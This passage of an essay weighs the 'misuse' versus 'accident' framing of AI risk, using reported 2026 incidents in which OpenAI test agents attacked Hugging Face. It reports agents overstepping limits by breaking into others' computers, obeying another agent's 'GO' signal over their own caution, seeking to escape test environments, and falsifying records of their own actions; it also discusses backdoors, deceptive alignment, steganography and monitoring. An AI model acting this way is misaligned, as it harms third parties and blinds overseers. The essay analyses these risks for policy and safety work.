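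Byrnes's main reply was that what a developer wants still matters. He asked readers to compare an AI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on with one that does so because they wanted it to. He found that newcomers tend to assume warnings about AI are about evil developers, even after he has told them many times that he means the other case. This misunderstanding is hard to correct without separate terms for the two cases. Krueger would instead have people spell out what they mean each time, which is good advice for a research paper but hard to follow on a form or in the title of a law.

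Rob Bensinger, another participant, raised a practical problem with replacing "accident" with "recklessness". An engineer who hears about the risk of recklessness will ask whether he feels reckless, decide that he doesn't, and stop worrying. Bensinger also thought that a would-be dictator losing control of his AI should count as an accident, since what he wanted no longer matters.

Byrnes conceded to Krueger that "misuse" and "accident" don't cover every catastrophe. If two countries fight a war with advanced AI on each side and everyone dies in the crossfire, he wouldn't call the result either one. That seems right, and the words are still usable. People can sort many events into accidents and attacks as long as they don't insist that every event is one or the other, or that calling something an accident settles who was at fault.

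### Misaligned coalitions

Richard Ngo would drop the distinction between misuse and misalignment. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research he did at OpenAI, he argues that the distinction made sense when AI systems were tools. Once they are agents, a malicious user simply tells one to do something, and what follows looks much like misalignment, differing only in how it began. He proposes the term "misaligned coalition" for a group of humans and AIs that tries to seize power illegitimately, and he thinks one usually needn't know which of them is in charge.

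Ngo supports this with pairs of problems, one from each side, that he thinks call for similar work. The 2026 incidents allow a rough test of whether they do.

He pairs monitoring users with monitoring models. This works quite well for agents. An agent's chain of thought could reveal an attack on Hugging Face whether or not a criminal ordered it, and the same alarm could stop it. Monitoring users alone would have missed the July attack, because there were no users. The combination works less well for chatbots, where a user's plan may show only over weeks of innocent-looking requests.

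Another of Ngo's pairs, and his best, is jailbreaks and steganography, which means hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text. He argues that in both, a person or another AI gives a model an input that makes it misbehave. One of OpenAI's agents had reasoned that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real systems, but when another agent openly posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first took this as permission and continued. OpenAI now trains its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which should also help against human manipulators. It can't train them to ignore one another entirely, because it also sells systems in which agents work together.

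Ngo's third comparison is between backdoors and deceptive alignment. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it meets a trigger that somebody planted in its training, while a deceptively aligned model behaves well until it has a reason not to. In both cases engineers look for inputs that would make a model suddenly behave very differently, so they can probably share search tools. Their next steps are less similar, because a backdoor has an author. The developer can look for the person who tampered with the data and for other models that person may have reached. The incidents of 2026 are little help in understanding either problem, because most of the attackers turned to attacking gradually. OpenAI found that the longer an agent worked on a task, the more likely it was to look for a way out of its test environment.

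Finally, Ngo compares a rogue AI with a small group of people who use AI to concentrate power. He thinks that for government policy, who the actors are matters more than whether humans or AIs lead them. To keep biological weapons from terrorists, a government might restrict the publication of powerful models. To defend against a hostile state, which will have such models anyway, it might prefer to publish them so that more people can work on defences. A misaligned model on one server in the Bahamas likewise poses a different problem from one that an army uses everywhere.

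This is a useful warning against treating misuse as a single problem, but it doesn't show that leadership is unimportant. The group that attacked Hugging Face had coordinators, assignments and hundreds of members, so it resembled a coalition, though without any humans in it. OpenAI controlled the computers every member ran on, so it could shut down the model behind most of them within days of discovering what had happened. If a criminal had led a similar group from his own computers, OpenAI could have done little. The definition also requires an attempt to seize power. The agents gained a lot of control over other people's computers, but apparently only to pass a test.

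### Punishment and correction

The better defence of the distinction is that it helps people choose a remedy once they know the cause. Another participant in the discussion of Krueger's post compared AI with guns. When an actor mistakes a real gun for a prop, the participant argued, the remedy is better procedures on the film set, while the remedy for a school shooting is better laws and security. Krueger replied that AI is very unlike a gun, and that the distinction might be useful only in very limited contexts. Choosing a remedy is one of those contexts, and it comes up after every incident.

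A criminal can decide that a crime isn't worth the risk. Suppose a hacker could steal data worth £15,000 but has a 10% chance of being caught and fined £200,000. The fine would cost him £20,000 on average, which is more than the data is worth, so on average he would lose money by trying. If the police get better at catching hackers, fewer people will attack, and those deterred will include people the police have never heard of.

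OpenAI's agents also faced something like a penalty, since they expected the scorer to disqualify them for cheating, but this didn't make them honest. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' collection showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in falsifying some entries, though only in small trials. Human criminals hide evidence too, but a developer can change what the offender is inclined to do, which the police can't. OpenAI now rewards its models for recognising that a task is impossible and stopping.

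Correcting an AI model also corrects every copy of it, whereas imprisoning one member of a gang leaves the others free. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same research model, so OpenAI could deal with nearly all of them by restricting access to one set of weights.

When a criminal does give the order, the police can arrest him and the developer can find out why its model obeyed. OpenAI expects criminals to use groups of agents like this one deliberately, so investigators will have to establish whether anyone ordered an attack. A criminal may go free if they assume that a break-in was another accident, but if they assume that someone ordered it, they may spend months looking for him while other copies of the model keep doing the same thing.

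When OpenAI came forward in July, it wasn't clear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement. If detectives pursued the complaint, they would find about 700 attackers, nearly all of them copies of a model that OpenAI has since shut down, and the only people they could question would be those who ran the test.
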